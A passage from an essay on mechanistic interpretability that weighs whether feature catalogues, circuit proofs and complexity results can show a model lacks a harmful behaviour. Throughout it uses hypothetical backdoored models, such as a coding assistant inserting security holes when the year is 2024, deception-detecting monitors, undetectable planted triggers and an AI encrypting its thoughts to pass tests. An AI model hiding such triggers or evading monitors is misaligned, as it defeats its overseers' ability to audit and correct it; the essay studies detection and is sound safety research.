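Sharkey's reply assumes that researchers can tell which part of a network matters. Interpretability researchers debate this in the dialogue *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* One participant thought that an explanation of a large model would have to account for about 99 per cent of its improvement over a crude baseline that predicts words from their frequencies. The participant estimated that losing a little over 2 per cent of this improvement would reduce GPT-4 to the level of GPT-3.5. An explanation that accounted for 90 per cent might therefore cover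 only abilities that weaker models also have, and miss the ones that make the stronger model dangerous.

Another participant replied that much of the safety-relevant difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 probably comes from a few crucial places where only GPT-4 is right. If so, researchers could study those places directly and ignore most of the rest. But the participant was pessimistic about ruling out a deceptive feature by listing every feature, and thought this would need a standard more like 99.9 per cent.

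### Structure in the catalogue

People can use a large database because they can look things up in it and because its entries share a format, so someone who understands one row can read the others. Olah compares a network's features to a database and hopes that feature families will help in the same way. In vision models, the features in some families vary by orientation, scale or hue, and the circuits that build them vary correspondingly. Someone who understands the detector for one orientation therefore largely understands the others.

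Similar families in language models could save a lot of work. If a model had one neuron for each of 10,000 tokens in each of 20 languages, the phrase "token X in language Y", with lists of the tokens and languages, would describe all 200,000 of these neurons. Olah can also imagine families of features for prominent people or for emotions.

He sees this as using the same method twice. The space of possible activations is exponentially large, and dividing it into features makes it manageable. If there are too many features, researchers will need to find some organisation among them.

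This hope still requires compression. Olah can accept many entries, but he needs a description of how they are organised that is much shorter than the entries themselves. The 200,000 token neurons would meet this condition, but not if they had nothing in common, even if each made perfect sense on its own. Sharkey doesn't rely on understandable pieces alone either. If the descriptions of individual features are too long in total, he suggests in his plan describing the network at a higher level, perhaps by training more sparse autoencoders to find groups of features that act together.

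*Branch Specialization*, a study of vision models that Olah cites, offers some evidence for such organisation. It found that when a network's architecture has separate branches, similar neurons gather in the same branch, though this pattern broke down in later layers. A small experiment in the same study suggested that neurons also organise themselves in networks without branches, and that researchers could recover a map of them from the strength of their connections. Superposition may hide such a map in language models, because features that share a neuron may be unrelated. Olah expects the structure to reappear once researchers can undo superposition, but he calls all of these ideas extremely speculative.

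The work a catalogue requires also depends on whether the same features appear in many networks. If they do, researchers could learn them once, much as chemists learn the periodic table. Otherwise, researchers would have to repeat most of the work for each new model.

Olah doesn't expect people to reason only from the catalogue. Mathematicians rarely reason from the axioms of set theory, though in principle they can go back to them to check a claim. Similarly, researchers might mostly work with short, high-level accounts of a network and use the catalogue to check them, so they would need both.

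### Looking up one answer at a time

In the forum post *You May Want to Know About Locally Decodable Codes*, Gietelink Oldenziel suggests that an explanation of a network, unlike a ZIP file of its weights, also needs to be easy to consult. A reader should be able to answer a question about one part of the network by reading a small part of the explanation, whereas a standard ZIP file has to be unpacked from the beginning.

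Let $|E|$ be the length of an explanation and $r(q)$ the amount one has to read to answer the question $q$. The compression standard limits $|E|$. Gietelink Oldenziel suggests that understanding may require both $|E|$ and $r(q)$ to be small. A middle position between the two standards is to let $|E|$ be as large as necessary and require only that $r(q)$ be small.

For example, a ten-terabyte manual with 200-byte entries has 50 billion entries. If they are sorted, a reader can find any one of them by looking at no more than 36. Answering a question that depends on fifty entries then requires looking at 1,800 entries at most, or 360 kilobytes, which is about four parts in a hundred million of the manual.

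Gietelink Oldenziel's model for this kind of access is the locally decodable code. Such a code turns a message into a longer string of bits, from which one can recover any single bit of the message by reading only a few positions, even if some of the string is corrupted. The Hadamard code is a simple example. For a message with bits $x_1, \dots, x_k$, it contains one entry for every subset $S$ of the positions, which records whether the bits in that subset add up to an odd or an even number:

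$$c_S = \sum_{i \in S} x_i \pmod 2 .$$

To recover $x_i$, pick a random subset $S$, and let $S'$ be the same subset with position $i$ added if it was missing or removed if it was there. Then read two entries and add them:

$$c_S + c_{S'} = x_i \pmod 2 .$$

Each of the other bits contributes to both entries or to neither, so it cancels out. If 5 per cent of the entries are wrong, each of the two readings has a 5 per cent chance of hitting a wrong one, so the answer is correct at least 90 per cent of the time. Repeating the procedure with other subsets and taking the majority answer increases confidence. But the code has $2^k$ entries, so a message of only 20 bits needs more than a million entries.

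Gietelink Oldenziel notes that the length of any code that can be decoded with only two readings must grow exponentially with the length of the message. He wonders whether understanding involves a similar trade-off between being concise and being easy to consult.

I̶t is doubtful that the trade-off is so severe for explanations.

These codes are exponentially long because they protect against corruption. If nothing is corrupted, one can store the message as it is and read any bit directly, without adding length. A catalogue will contain some wrong labels, but researchers can test labels against the network instead of storing every fact many times. One commenter pointed out that the method behind ZIP is fairly easy to adapt for local access. For instance, one can divide a file into blocks and compress each separately. The result is somewhat longer because the method can't use patterns that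 run across blocks, but it isn't exponentially longer.

A bigger problem with the analogy is that a locally decodable code recovers pieces of the original message. For a network, those pieces would be individual weights, which auditors seldom care about. Another commenter asked why the parts of an explanation should correspond to parts of the original file when they could be more abstract. A further comment gives the example of a matrix of four numbers that rotates points by a fixed angle. Someone who knows that the matrix is a rotation understands it better than someone who can look up any of the four numbers.

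The middle position therefore depends on which questions people ask. Finding which features led the coding assistant to write a particular line may require only a few entries. Describing what the model does when it doesn't know the answer could easily involve thousands, and determining whether any prompt makes it insert security holes might involve all of them.

### Machine readers

Reading a book as long as *Moby-Dick* takes about 14 hours, so one person would need 70,000 years of full-time work to read a manual as long as ten million of them. At four bytes per token, the manual is 2.5 trillion tokens long, and a thousand copies of a language model, each reading 10,000 tokens per second, would finish it in about three days. Machines could also write the manual. Olah calls work by Bills and colleagues on automated interpretability an interesting proof of concept, and he thinks there is a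 significant chance this approach will be very important. AI seems to be improving exponentially, and interpretability may only keep up by using that improvement.

Some sceptics also rely on AI to do the work of interpretation. One commenter on *Sparsify* gave ambitious bottom-up interpretability about a 5 per cent chance of full success before AI greatly speeds up the research. The commenter counted it as a success if people knew how to interpret a large model once powerful AI systems were available to do the labour, even if they hadn't yet interpreted one themselves.

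Olah worries about trusting one AI system to audit another, and he suspects that many ways around this problem would make interpretability likely to fail in the same cases as other approaches to safety. For example, developers might trust the auditor because it behaved well in tests. If models can learn to behave well only in tests, the tests may miss faults in both the auditor and the model it audits. Olah is more comfortable with a middle ground where AI speeds up the research but people still verify the important parts.

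The machine reader's claims are easier to check when they say something is present than when they say it is absent. If it reports that a feature for the year 2024 leads to features for security holes, a person can look at those entries and test the model. If it reports finding nothing suspicious, there is no short list of entries to check.

### Pieces that don't make sense alone

The argument so far assumes that a network divides into pieces that people can understand one at a time. A researcher on Google DeepMind's language model interpretability team, writing in a personal capacity, has questioned two assumptions behind this: that networks represent everything they know as directions in activation space, and that each direction has a single meaning that people can grasp in isolation. If both were true, a large enough catalogue of features would completely describe the network. The researcher,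 who works on sparse autoencoders, accepts that networks represent many things as directions but doubts that they represent everything this way.

The critic compares a growing list of features to Borges's story "Funes the Memorious", about a man with a perfect memory who is incapable of abstraction. Funes gives every number its own name, and can't understand that this is the opposite of a number system. A defender of catalogues could answer that a perfect memory is what an auditor needs to find out what happened on one particular input. But nobody can tell from Funes's names whether one number is larger than another, and an auditor who wants to compare many features has the same difficulty with an unorganised list. The comparison is a good objection to a list of unrelated entries, but a weaker one to feature families, which would provide some of the structure that a number system has.

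A catalogue can also divide things in the wrong way. Suppose a network represents coloured shapes with three features for colour (red, blue and green) and three for shape (circle, triangle and square). A large enough sparse autoencoder may instead learn nine entries, one for each combination. All nine labels, such as "red circle", are accurate, but they don't show that the network treats colour and shape separately. The gap grows with the number of attributes. For ten attributes with ten values each, a list of combinations has ten billion entries, while a list of the individual values has a hundred.

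One reply is that researchers can choose the dictionary with the shorter description. This works here only if they count the dictionary itself. If all nine combinations are equally common and each feature is either on or off, specifying the object takes $\log_2 9 \approx 3.2$ bits with either dictionary, because three colours and three shapes also give nine possibilities. The dictionary with six entries gives a shorter total description because it has three fewer directions to store. Researchers could also train the autoencoder without green triangles. The six features would still describe a green triangle correctly, while a dictionary of combinations would have no entry for it.

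Some variables may have no meaning outside the computation that uses them. For example, programmers often use a counter to track how many times a program has repeated a step. The counter has a simple job, but it needn't correspond to anything in the program's input or output. If a network had such a variable, researchers who looked only at the texts that activate it would struggle to identify it.

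Sharkey anticipates this problem, noting that some features only make sense in terms of other hidden features. He proposes describing features in several rounds. Researchers, or machines, would first describe each feature by what activates it, then by what it does in later layers, and then repeat the process using the improved descriptions of neighbouring features. He cites earlier work on a vision model in which some features at first looked like plain curve detectors, but the weights showed that curves in the opposite orientation suppressed them.

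Some evidence suggests that people can understand counter-like variables in context. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained language models with most weights set to zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections. They then pruned each model to isolate the circuit responsible for a simple task. Some neurons in these circuits track how deeply a list is nested, and the circuits are small enough to make the neurons' role clear. This answers only part of the objection, because nesting depth is also a property of the text. A variable that counted the network's own internal steps would be harder to identify. Gao and colleagues also found that making the weights sparser reduces capability, so their result doesn't show that the same variables are easy to find in ordinary models.

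The critic also makes a more general version of this objection, based on Wittgenstein's idea that meaning is use. On this view, a feature's meaning depends on how the rest of the network uses it, which may vary between circuits. While studying how small models handle relative clauses, the critic found features that seemed to record whether a noun was singular or plural, but the texts that most strongly activated them suggested more specific roles. A participant in *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* makes a similar point about a neuron that responds to French. It may be doing something nobody understands, but only on French text. There are several such neurons, so they probably don't all do the same thing.

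Describing each feature by its uses as well as its causes would help, but it would make the entries depend on one another. If each entry refers to 20 others and a reader has to follow the references for three steps, understanding one feature could require reading up to 8,420 other entries. Programmers avoid this problem because they can usually call a function without reading its code if they know what it takes in and returns. The local standard needs something similar for networks. A reader may have to follow some references to understand a piece, but must be able to stop fairly soon.

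The hardest objection to answer is that a network may contain knowledge that no feature represents. The critic takes this idea from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who called such knowledge tacit. A chess player may never move a knight illegally, yet have no stored rule about knights, only habits that together produce legal moves. Similarly, the game-playing program AlphaZero might choose one move over another because it searched many continuations and the first move did better on average. The reason for the choice may not be found in any single place in the system.

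After training a sparse autoencoder with 34 million entries, researchers at Anthropic suggested that there might be orders of magnitude more features to find, partly because models can recall facts for which nobody has found a feature. That inference assumes that each fact has its own feature. If some facts don't, a missing feature doesn't always mean that the catalogue of features is unfinished.

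A defender of the local standard can reply that the pieces don't have to be features. Perhaps nothing in AlphaZero represents the reason for a move, but people understand how a tree search works and can follow each step. AXRP's interview with Sharkey describes a later shift in this direction. After noticing conceptual and practical problems with sparse autoencoders, he and his colleagues began to divide up a network's parameters instead of its activations. The resulting pieces would be things the network does, whether or not any feature represents them.

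This reply works less well for goals. The critic points out that a bacterium behaves as if it were trying to leave as many descendants as possible, although nothing inside it represents that aim. Many separate behaviours together have this effect, and a biologist could describe each one correctly without mentioning reproduction. Similarly, a language model might mislead people through hundreds of small habits, none of which looks deceptive by itself. An auditor who searched the catalogue for deception would find no entry for it, and would have to see what the habits have in common to notice the problem.

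## What theory requires for a claim that a behaviour is absent

An auditor who searches a catalogue of features for deception and finds none may want to conclude that the model never deceives anyone. Elhage and colleagues suggested in 2022 that a complete list of a network's features might support such a conclusion, because researchers could then make universally quantified statements, meaning statements about every feature. They consider this a significant step towards saying that certain types of circuit don't exist. They also hope it would help with dangers that nobody has thought of, since a complete list would in a sense cover everything the network does. Olah took up the idea in 2023, but called it vague and highly speculative, and thought it would require solving both superposition and the problem of scale.

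In *Charbel-Raphaël and Lucius discuss Interpretability*, a dialogue between two researchers, Charbel-Raphaël calls the proposal "enumerative safety" and objects that the procedure is very poorly specified. It becomes more definite if one writes out the argument:

1. For every input, if the network shows the harmful behaviour on that input, then some harmful feature on the list is active.
2. No feature on the list is harmful.
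3. Therefore the network doesn't show the harmful behaviour on any input.

An auditor can check that no listed feature is harmful, because the list is finite. Showing that every harmful behaviour involves a harmful feature on the list is much harder, because that claim still covers every possible input. It holds only if the list is complete, each label is right on all inputs and not just typical ones, harmless features never combine to produce harm, and nothing relevant happens outside the features.

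Even the claim that no listed feature is harmful needs some revision. A coding assistant that reviews other people's code needs a feature for security holes, and a model that can discuss novels probably has one for deception. A search for features with alarming labels would therefore flag even a perfectly safe model. The auditor needs to show that no circuit uses these features harmfully, such as by making the assistant write a security hole when the year is 2024. This is presumably why Elhage and colleagues wrote about types of circuit.

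### Whether the list is complete

Elhage and colleagues note that a complete list of features would be easy to obtain for a network without superposition, because each feature would be a neuron. Conversely, someone who had the complete list for a network with superposition could use it to convert the network's activations into those of a larger network without superposition.

In a network with superposition, researchers have to learn the list from data, and a dictionary can only learn features that occur in its data. If a feature is active on one token in ten billion, the probability that it never occurs in a training set of ten billion tokens is about $e^{-1}$, or 37 per cent. If it occurs once or twice, the dictionary is very unlikely to include an entry for it. A trigger chosen because it never appears in ordinary text would be even less likely to get one. A learned list therefore has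 the same weakness as a behavioural test, because both depend on a sample of inputs.

Researchers usually judge a dictionary by how well it reconstructs activations, or by how much the model's output changes when the reconstruction replaces them. Neither measure is sensitive to rare features. Bushnaq adds that the second becomes less informative as models improve. Destroying 95 per cent of GPT-2's circuits might make its output look quite different, but GPT-4 might still get most common predictions roughly right with the remaining 5 per cent. The same small change in output could therefore hide far more lost structure in a stronger model.

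Some lists are complete by construction, such as a list of all the neurons or all the weights, but people can't understand most of their entries. So far researchers have had to choose between a list they know to be complete and one they can mostly read.

### Whether the labels are right

Suppose researchers have a complete list of 10 million features and have correctly labelled 99.9 per cent of them. That leaves 10,000 features that nobody understands.

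Whether the 10,000 unlabelled features matter depends on which features they are. Suppose an auditor initially thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the network contains one harmful feature, and does not find it among the labelled features. If the harmful feature was as likely as any other to have a label, the chance that it exists falls to about 1 in 9,000, which is strong evidence of absence, though not proof. But rarely active features are harder to label, and a feature for a secret trigger would be very rarely active. If it had a 50 per cent chance of being unlabelled, the auditor should still think there is about a 1 in 19 chance that it exists.

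This assumes that the other labels are correct, which is hard to establish. The label "active only on French text" is itself an absence claim, because it means that text without French never activates the feature. A catalogue of 10 million such labels replaces one absence claim about the network with 10 million about its parts. Testing each label on 1,000 texts would take 10 billion tests, and a label that passed every test could still be wrong on up to 0.3 per cent of texts.

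The number of labels makes the requirement stricter. If mistakes are independent, the auditor can be 95 per cent confident that all 10 million labels are right only if each has at most about a 1 in 200 million chance of being wrong. Checking a random sample falls far short of showing this. If 1,000 randomly chosen labels are all correct, as many as 30,000 of the 10 million may still be wrong.

Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, proposes a test of feature explanations in the December 2025 essay *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. Researchers would use each explanation to predict when its feature should be active, replace the real activations with these predictions, and check whether the model still performs as well. If it does, that is good evidence that the explanations are right on average. But an explanation that is wrong only on prompts containing a trigger would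 hardly change the model's average performance. Gao also says that every existing technique scores exactly zero on the strictest metrics researchers can devise, so in practice they have to use weaker ones.

### Combinations of harmless features

As noted earlier, a feature for the year 2024 ($a$) and a feature for writing code ($b$) may be harmless separately and harmful together. Suppose each is 1 when active and 0 otherwise, and a neuron in a later layer computes

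$$\max(0,\; a + b - 1.5).$$

Suppose a neuron reads two features, "the year is 2024" and "writing code", and outputs 0 if only one is active and 0.5 if both are. If that neuron makes the model insert a security hole, both feature labels are correct, and neither is a cause for concern. A complete list of features could include the harmful feature that the neuron represents, but a network may spread the same computation over many neurons that also do other things, and then the list has no obvious entry for it.

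Ten million features form about $5 \times 10^{13}$ pairs. At 20 tokens per pair, the thousand machine readers that could finish a ten-terabyte manual in three days would need a little over three years to read them all, which is a lot of computation but not an absurd amount. The same machines would need more than ten million years to read the roughly $1.7 \times 10^{20}$ combinations of three features.

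The auditor might not have to check every pair of features. If each feature interacted with only 20 others, there would be 100 million pairs to check, and the machines could process their descriptions in under four minutes. So the size of the problem depends much more on how sparsely the features are connected than on how many there are. But the auditor would also have to show that no other pair interacts on any input. In a language model, this is hard to show from the weights alone, because attention heads move different information between positions depending on the prompt.

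Checking every connected pair and triple of features would still miss a harmful pattern made up of hundreds of small behaviours. The enumeration argument works best for harms that depend on a few strongly connected features, which may well include a planted trigger but may not include a general tendency to mislead people.

### What happens outside the features

A dictionary also leaves out part of the activations it describes. The published GPT-2 dictionary captures 93 per cent of the variance. Variance is proportional to the square of length, so the part left over is typically about a quarter as long as the activation vector, measured from the average ($\sqrt{0.07} \approx 0.26$). Later layers still receive this remainder. It may include noise and features that the dictionary lacks. It may also include structure that doesn't fit the dictionary's format, since, as Bushnaq points out, the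 features a model uses don't have to form a dictionary for its activations.

The obvious test, deleting the remainder and seeing whether the model's behaviour changes, can understate what the remainder does because networks can partly make up for damage, which researchers call self-repair. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, disabled individual attention heads in models of several families and sizes and found that later components compensated. The compensation was incomplete and varied a lot between prompts, and sometimes it overshot. Suppose a head normally adds 2 points to a word's score. If later components make up 1.5 points when researchers disable it, the score falls by only half a point, and the head looks much less important than it is.

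Rushing and Nanda studied attention heads, so their result may not apply to what a dictionary leaves out. But it does mean that a small change in output is weak evidence that the deleted part did little. If the network contains knowledge that no feature represents, like the chess player's knowledge of knights, which isn't stored as a rule, deleting features one at a time may not reveal it either.

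### How testing compares

Testing avoids all of these conditions. If each trial has probability $p$ of failure, the probability of seeing no failures in $n$ independent trials is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

This is where the earlier bound of 3 in 10,000 came from. A million random trials without a failure would lower the bound to about 3 in a million, again with 95 per cent confidence, which still allows up to 3,000 failures in a billion uses. To lower the bound to one in a billion, the auditor would need three billion such trials.

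The auditor can calculate this bound without knowing the network's mechanism, but the trials have to resemble the model's actual use. A secret trigger makes that assumption unreliable. If the trigger is one particular sequence of ten tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, the probability that a million random ten-token prompts include it is about $10^{-41}$, but somebody who knows the trigger can use it every time.

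Enumeration could in principle find such a trigger, because the mechanism that responds to it is in the weights whether or not anyone types the trigger. But nobody knows how to quantify confidence in the result. If an auditor were 90 per cent sure of each of the four conditions, and the conditions were independent, the argument would justify only about 66 per cent confidence in its conclusion.

Developers can combine the two kinds of evidence. The forum post *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* presents interpretability as one of several safeguards, able to add to what developers learn from testing a model from the outside. This makes sense if the methods fail for different reasons. If tests and a search of the features would each miss half of all hidden triggers, and their failures were independent, together they would miss a quarter. They would miss more if triggers absent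 from the tests were also absent from the data used to train the dictionary.

### Ruling out structure everywhere else

A commenter on Gao's essay objects more generally that no person could hold a full account of an AI system in their head, because reality is very detailed and AI systems inherit much of that detail. A person might only need to be able to answer any specific question, given enough time to load in the relevant details. But the commenter replies that answering perfectly would require arguing that no hidden structure anywhere in the network invalidates the answer. Even a narrow question would therefore require an account of the whole network.

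Suppose an auditor completely understands the circuit that a coding assistant uses for database queries, and that circuit always includes the check that prevents a common attack. Another circuit elsewhere in the network switches this one off when the year is 2024. The auditor's description of the first circuit, however good, would not reveal that the second exists.

This is a strong objection to certainty, but many uses of local explanations don't require certainty. A developer who wants to explain why a model wrote one suspicious line can test the explanation by suppressing a feature. Hidden structure may still make the explanation incomplete, for example because a backup circuit would have done the same thing. But the model still wrote the line, and suppressing the feature still prevented it. In contrast, a single overlooked circuit can make a claim about every possible input false.

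Contrary to the objection, an auditor can sometimes rule out interference from the rest of the network by bounding its effect, without knowing its details. Suppose a model inserts a security hole only if some internal score rises above 0, and the circuit that the auditor understands never gives a score above −4. If the rest of the network can't add more than 3 points on any input, the score never rises above −1 and the behaviour is absent. If the best available bound is 5 points, the score might reach 1, so the auditor can't tell whether the behaviour is absent. Researchers working on compact proofs, which are formal guarantees that take much less computation to check than running the network on every input, try to find bounds that are tight enough to be useful.

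The commenter also considers the weaker goal of finding good heuristic arguments instead of proofs. The commenter used to be more optimistic about this, but now thinks that self-repair and "negative heads" make it hard in practice. Negative heads are attention heads that reduce the likelihood of the answer the rest of the network supports. A researcher who has found every component that supports an answer may still predict the output wrongly, because other components make that answer less likely by an amount that depends on the prompt.

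Some researchers have lowered their aims accordingly. Neel Nanda, who runs the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, used to hope that the field would fully reverse-engineer AI models. In a summary of a 2025 interview with him, Wiblin writes that detecting 90 per cent of a model's concepts 90 per cent of the time should still help, if developers combine it with other techniques. Suppose the concept of deceiving users is active in a model during ten conversations, and a monitor has an independent 90 per cent chance of detecting it each time. The monitor would miss all ten only once in ten billion cases. But if deception is among the 10 per cent of concepts that the monitor never detects, the monitor will always miss all ten. Such a monitor would be very useful for catching a known kind of misbehaviour, but much less useful for showing that there is none.

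### How hard the questions are for a computer

Complexity theory studies how quickly the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. Two of its standard classes closely match claims that a behaviour is present or absent. A yes-or-no question is in the class NP if every "yes" answer has a short, easily checked proof. "Does the model insert a security hole on any prompt of up to 1,000 tokens?" is in NP because one prompt that triggers the behaviour proves the answer is "yes". A question is in coNP if every "no" answer has such a proof. "Is the behaviour absent?" is in coNP because the same prompt proves the answer is "no", but if the behaviour really is absent, there may be no short proof of that. The hardest questions in each class are called complete for it, and most theorists believe that no method answers them efficiently in every case.

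Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024), in *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, use these classes to compare local explanations, which cover one prediction, with global explanations, which cover a model's behaviour on all inputs. Their theorems show how much harder a question can become when it has to cover every input. They don't show whether the local standard or the compression standard is easier to meet, because by "feature" the paper means a part of the input, such as a pixel or a word, rather than something inside the network.

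A set of input features is sufficient for a prediction if fixing their values guarantees that prediction, whatever values the other features take. It is globally sufficient if this holds for every input. A feature is necessary if every sufficient set includes it, and redundant if removing it from a sufficient set always leaves a sufficient set. The table gives the results for neural networks with hidden layers. Theorists believe that the classes $\Sigma_2^P$ and $\Pi_2^P$ are harder than NP and coNP, and that #P, a class of counting problems, is harder still.

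| Question about a neural network | For one input | For all inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Is this set of features sufficient? | coNP-complete | coNP-complete |
| Is there a sufficient set of at most $k$ features? | $\Sigma_2^P$-complete | coNP-complete |
| Is this feature necessary? | Efficient | coNP-complete |
| Is this feature redundant? | $\Pi_2^P$-complete | coNP-complete |
| If these features are fixed, how often does the prediction stay the same? | #P-complete | #P-complete |

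Finding the smallest sufficient set is harder for one prediction than for all of them. This is less surprising given how many smallest sets a single prediction can have. Suppose a model takes 20 features, each 0 or 1, and answers "yes" if at least ten of them are 1. When all 20 are 1, any ten are sufficient for the answer, so there are 184,756 smallest sufficient sets. Bassan and colleagues prove that this number can grow exponentially with the number of features. But the smallest globally sufficient set is always unique, because it consists of exactly those features that affect the answer on at least one input, which in this example is all 20.

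The smallest globally sufficient set is easier to find partly because it is less informative. For a language model, nearly every position in the prompt matters to some output, so this set would probably be the whole prompt. An auditor would learn very little from it about how the model works.

The row about redundancy is the most relevant to an auditor. A feature is globally redundant if the model never uses it, so calling a feature redundant is an absence claim. Bassan and colleagues give the example of protected attributes such as gender, which a model shouldn't use in its decisions. "The model's decision never depends on the year" has the same form. An auditor can check such a claim efficiently for a decision tree (a model that applies a fixed series of tests), but checking it for a neural network is coNP-complete.

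The counting question is an example of a problem that is hard to solve exactly but easy to approximate. Computing exactly how often a prediction stays the same is the hardest problem in the table, both for one input and for all inputs, but testing about 10,000 random cases is enough to estimate the proportion to within a percentage point. Such sampling doesn't help with very rare events, for the same reason that a million tests don't rule out a trigger.

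### Circuits with formal guarantees

The results so far concern parts of the input, but searching for a circuit inside the network raises similar problems. Researchers usually propose a circuit by choosing some of the network's components, fixing the rest at constant values (called patching), and checking whether what remains behaves like the full network. They normally check this on a sample of inputs. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan replace the sample with proofs that cover whole regions of inputs.

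One of their guarantees covers changes to the input. Let $f_G$ be the full network and $f_C$ the circuit, with the other components fixed at values $\alpha$. The guarantee is that

$$\lVert f_C(z \mid \alpha) - f_G(z) \rVert \le \delta \quad \text{for every input } z \text{ in a region } Z.$$

The region might contain every image that differs only slightly, at each pixel, from one of a few chosen images. To prove the guarantee, a copy of the circuit is joined to the network so that both receive the same input. Verification software then checks whether the two outputs can differ by more than $\delta$ for any input in the region.

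Another guarantee covers changes to the rest of the network. The choice of constant values for the other components is somewhat arbitrary, and a circuit that works with one set may fail with another. This guarantee therefore keeps the input fixed at one of the chosen examples and lets the other components take any values that they would have on some input in the region. The circuit's output must stay within $\delta$ of the network's for all of these values. Hadad, Katz and Bassan can also certify both guarantees in a single query.

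In tests on standard vision models, circuits found by sampling could stop being faithful after even infinitesimal changes, while circuits found with the paper's methods came with certificates for the whole region. This is a good reason to distrust circuits checked only on examples. But the methods suit images better than text, because a pixel's brightness can change by a tiny amount, while a token can only be replaced by another token.

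An auditor could use such a guarantee to claim that a behaviour is absent. If the circuit's score for the behaviour stays more than $\delta$ below the threshold throughout the region, the network's score stays below the threshold too. This saves no work for a single behaviour, because establishing the guarantee requires analysing the full network and the circuit together, and the auditor could instead check the behaviour directly in the full network. It can save work when the auditor has many questions about the same region, because each one can then be checked on the small circuit, provided the margin is large enough.

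The guarantee also doesn't cover inputs outside the region. For example, if a black-and-white image has 784 pixels with brightness from 0 to 1, and each pixel can vary by 0.01 in either direction, the region around that image makes up about $10^{-1332}$ of all possible images. Although most images outside the region are meaningless noise, many are not.

Another comment on Gao's essay, from a mathematician, raises the possibility that no single explanation holds for all the relevant data, but that small regions, each with its own explanation, together cover it. This would disappoint anyone who wants a short account of the network. But the local standard could still support an absence claim in principle, without compressing the whole network, because a behaviour that is absent from every region is absent from all the data they cover. In practice there may be far too many regions to check.

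### What it means for a circuit to be minimal

Researchers generally prefer smaller circuits because they are easier to understand, and Hadad, Katz and Bassan distinguish four meanings of "minimal". They use a toy network with six components whose outputs are combined by XOR, an operation that returns 1 if an odd number of its inputs are 1. The network's inputs are $x_1$ and $x_2$, and its components compute

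$$v_1 = x_2, \quad v_2 = v_3 = x_1, \quad v_4 = v_5 = x_1 \oplus x_2, \quad v_6 = 0.$$

Since $v_2$ cancels $v_3$ and $v_4$ cancels $v_5$, the network simply outputs $x_2$.

The weakest meaning, quasi-minimality, comes from Adolfi and colleagues and requires only that the circuit contain at least one component whose removal makes it unfaithful. The first five components meet this condition, although four of them are unnecessary. Removing any single component from a locally minimal circuit makes it unfaithful. The circuit $\{v_1, v_2, v_3\}$ qualifies, but it stays faithful if $v_2$ and $v_3$ are removed together. Removing any group of components from a subset-minimal circuit, such as $\{v_2, v_4\}$, makes it unfaithful. Only $\{v_1\}$ has the smallest possible number of components.

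Stronger forms of minimality take more work. Adolfi and colleagues' method finds a quasi-minimal circuit using a number of checks that grows with the logarithm of the network's size, so a million components need about 20 checks. The method for locally minimal circuits may need a number proportional to the square of the size, or around a trillion for the same network. If each check is a formal proof about the whole network, even 20 may be too many.

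None of this makes it easier to show that a behaviour is absent. The circuits $\{v_1\}$ and $\{v_2, v_4\}$ both match the toy network on every input, but they describe different computations, and neither includes all the components the network uses. An auditor who removed components one at a time from $\{v_1, v_2, v_3\}$ would conclude that all three were essential. Small circuits are useful because people can read them, but the auditor still needs separate evidence about whatever the circuit leaves out.

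### Why worst-case results don't settle the matter

A problem is hard in the worst case if no efficient method solves every instance of it, though many instances may still be easy. For linear models, Bassan and colleagues prove hardness by encoding the subset-sum problem, which asks whether some of the numbers in a list add up to a given target. This problem is hard only when the numbers are very large. With 20 whole numbers below 100, there are fewer than 2,000 possible totals, so a computer can keep a list of them. Likewise, the proof does not apply to linear models whose weights are small whole numbers.

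This exception doesn't extend to networks with hidden layers, because even small weights can encode complicated logical formulas. But a network built to encode a logical puzzle may have little in common with one trained to predict text. Training might produce networks whose parts interact in relatively simple ways, which verification software might exploit. The theorems leave this possibility open, since they only rule out an efficient method that is guaranteed to work on every network. An auditor who wants an efficient method therefore has to rely on a property specific to trained networks, and show that the network in question has it.

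Cryptographers have proved, under standard assumptions, that a person who controls the training of certain kinds of model can plant behaviours that no efficient method can detect, even with full access to the weights. An auditor who receives weights from an untrusted source can't dismiss such a case as unlikely, because the source may have created it on purpose.

In ordinary training, nobody deliberately plants a hidden behaviour, and there is no obvious reason for one to end up concealed from an auditor. One commenter on Gao's essay still worries that, in the worst case, an AI system might encrypt its own thoughts and then pass every test. The complexity results don't show that this is likely. It would become more of a concern if developers trained a model, even unintentionally, to avoid detection by their interpretability tools, because training would then reward the model for becoming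 one of the hard cases.

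## Proofs and estimates for networks small enough to analyse completely

The hardness theorems leave open how much researchers can prove about one particular trained network. Several teams have studied this using networks small enough to run on every possible input, which shows how close each proven result is to the true value. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained networks to find the largest number in a list, a task they call Max-of-$K$, where $K$ is the length of the list. In the main experiments, each list had four whole numbers from 0 to 63.

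The simplest way to prove how accurate such a network is, called brute force, is to run it on every list. With $v$ possible numbers, there are $v^K$ lists of length $K$, or $64^4 = 16{,}777{,}216$ here. That is manageable, but each extra number in the list multiplies the work by at least 64. For lists of 20 numbers, Gross and colleagues estimate that brute force would take about $10^{21}$ times as much computation as training GPT-3. A compact proof has to establish something about all the lists without running the network on each one.

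### How the network finds the largest number

The networks are transformers, the type of network behind most language models, with only one attention head and 8,320 parameters. The head scores every number in the list, converts the scores into attention weights that add up to 1, and uses them to take a weighted average of the numbers' contributions. The network then rates all 64 possible answers and outputs the one with the highest rating.

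Gross and colleagues found that a number's attention score depends almost entirely on its size, rising by about 1.24 each time the number increases by 1. Attention grows exponentially with the score, so each number gets about $e^{1.24} \approx 3.5$ times as much attention as the number just below it. In the example, 50 gets around $10^{16}$ times as much as 20. The head then copies whatever it attends to. Copying is unreliable for numbers below about 7, but this only matters if all four numbers are that small, which happens in roughly one list in 7,000.

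The order of the list hardly matters. When Gross and colleagues deleted its effect on attention, average accuracy went from 99.92 to 99.93 per cent. The last number in the list also has a small effect on the answer that bypasses the attention head.

One sentence is therefore enough to explain the network: it attends mostly to the largest number and copies it. This explanation fits the experiments, but it doesn't guarantee anything yet, because the small influences it ignores might still combine to produce wrong answers on some lists.

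### Turning the mechanism into a proof

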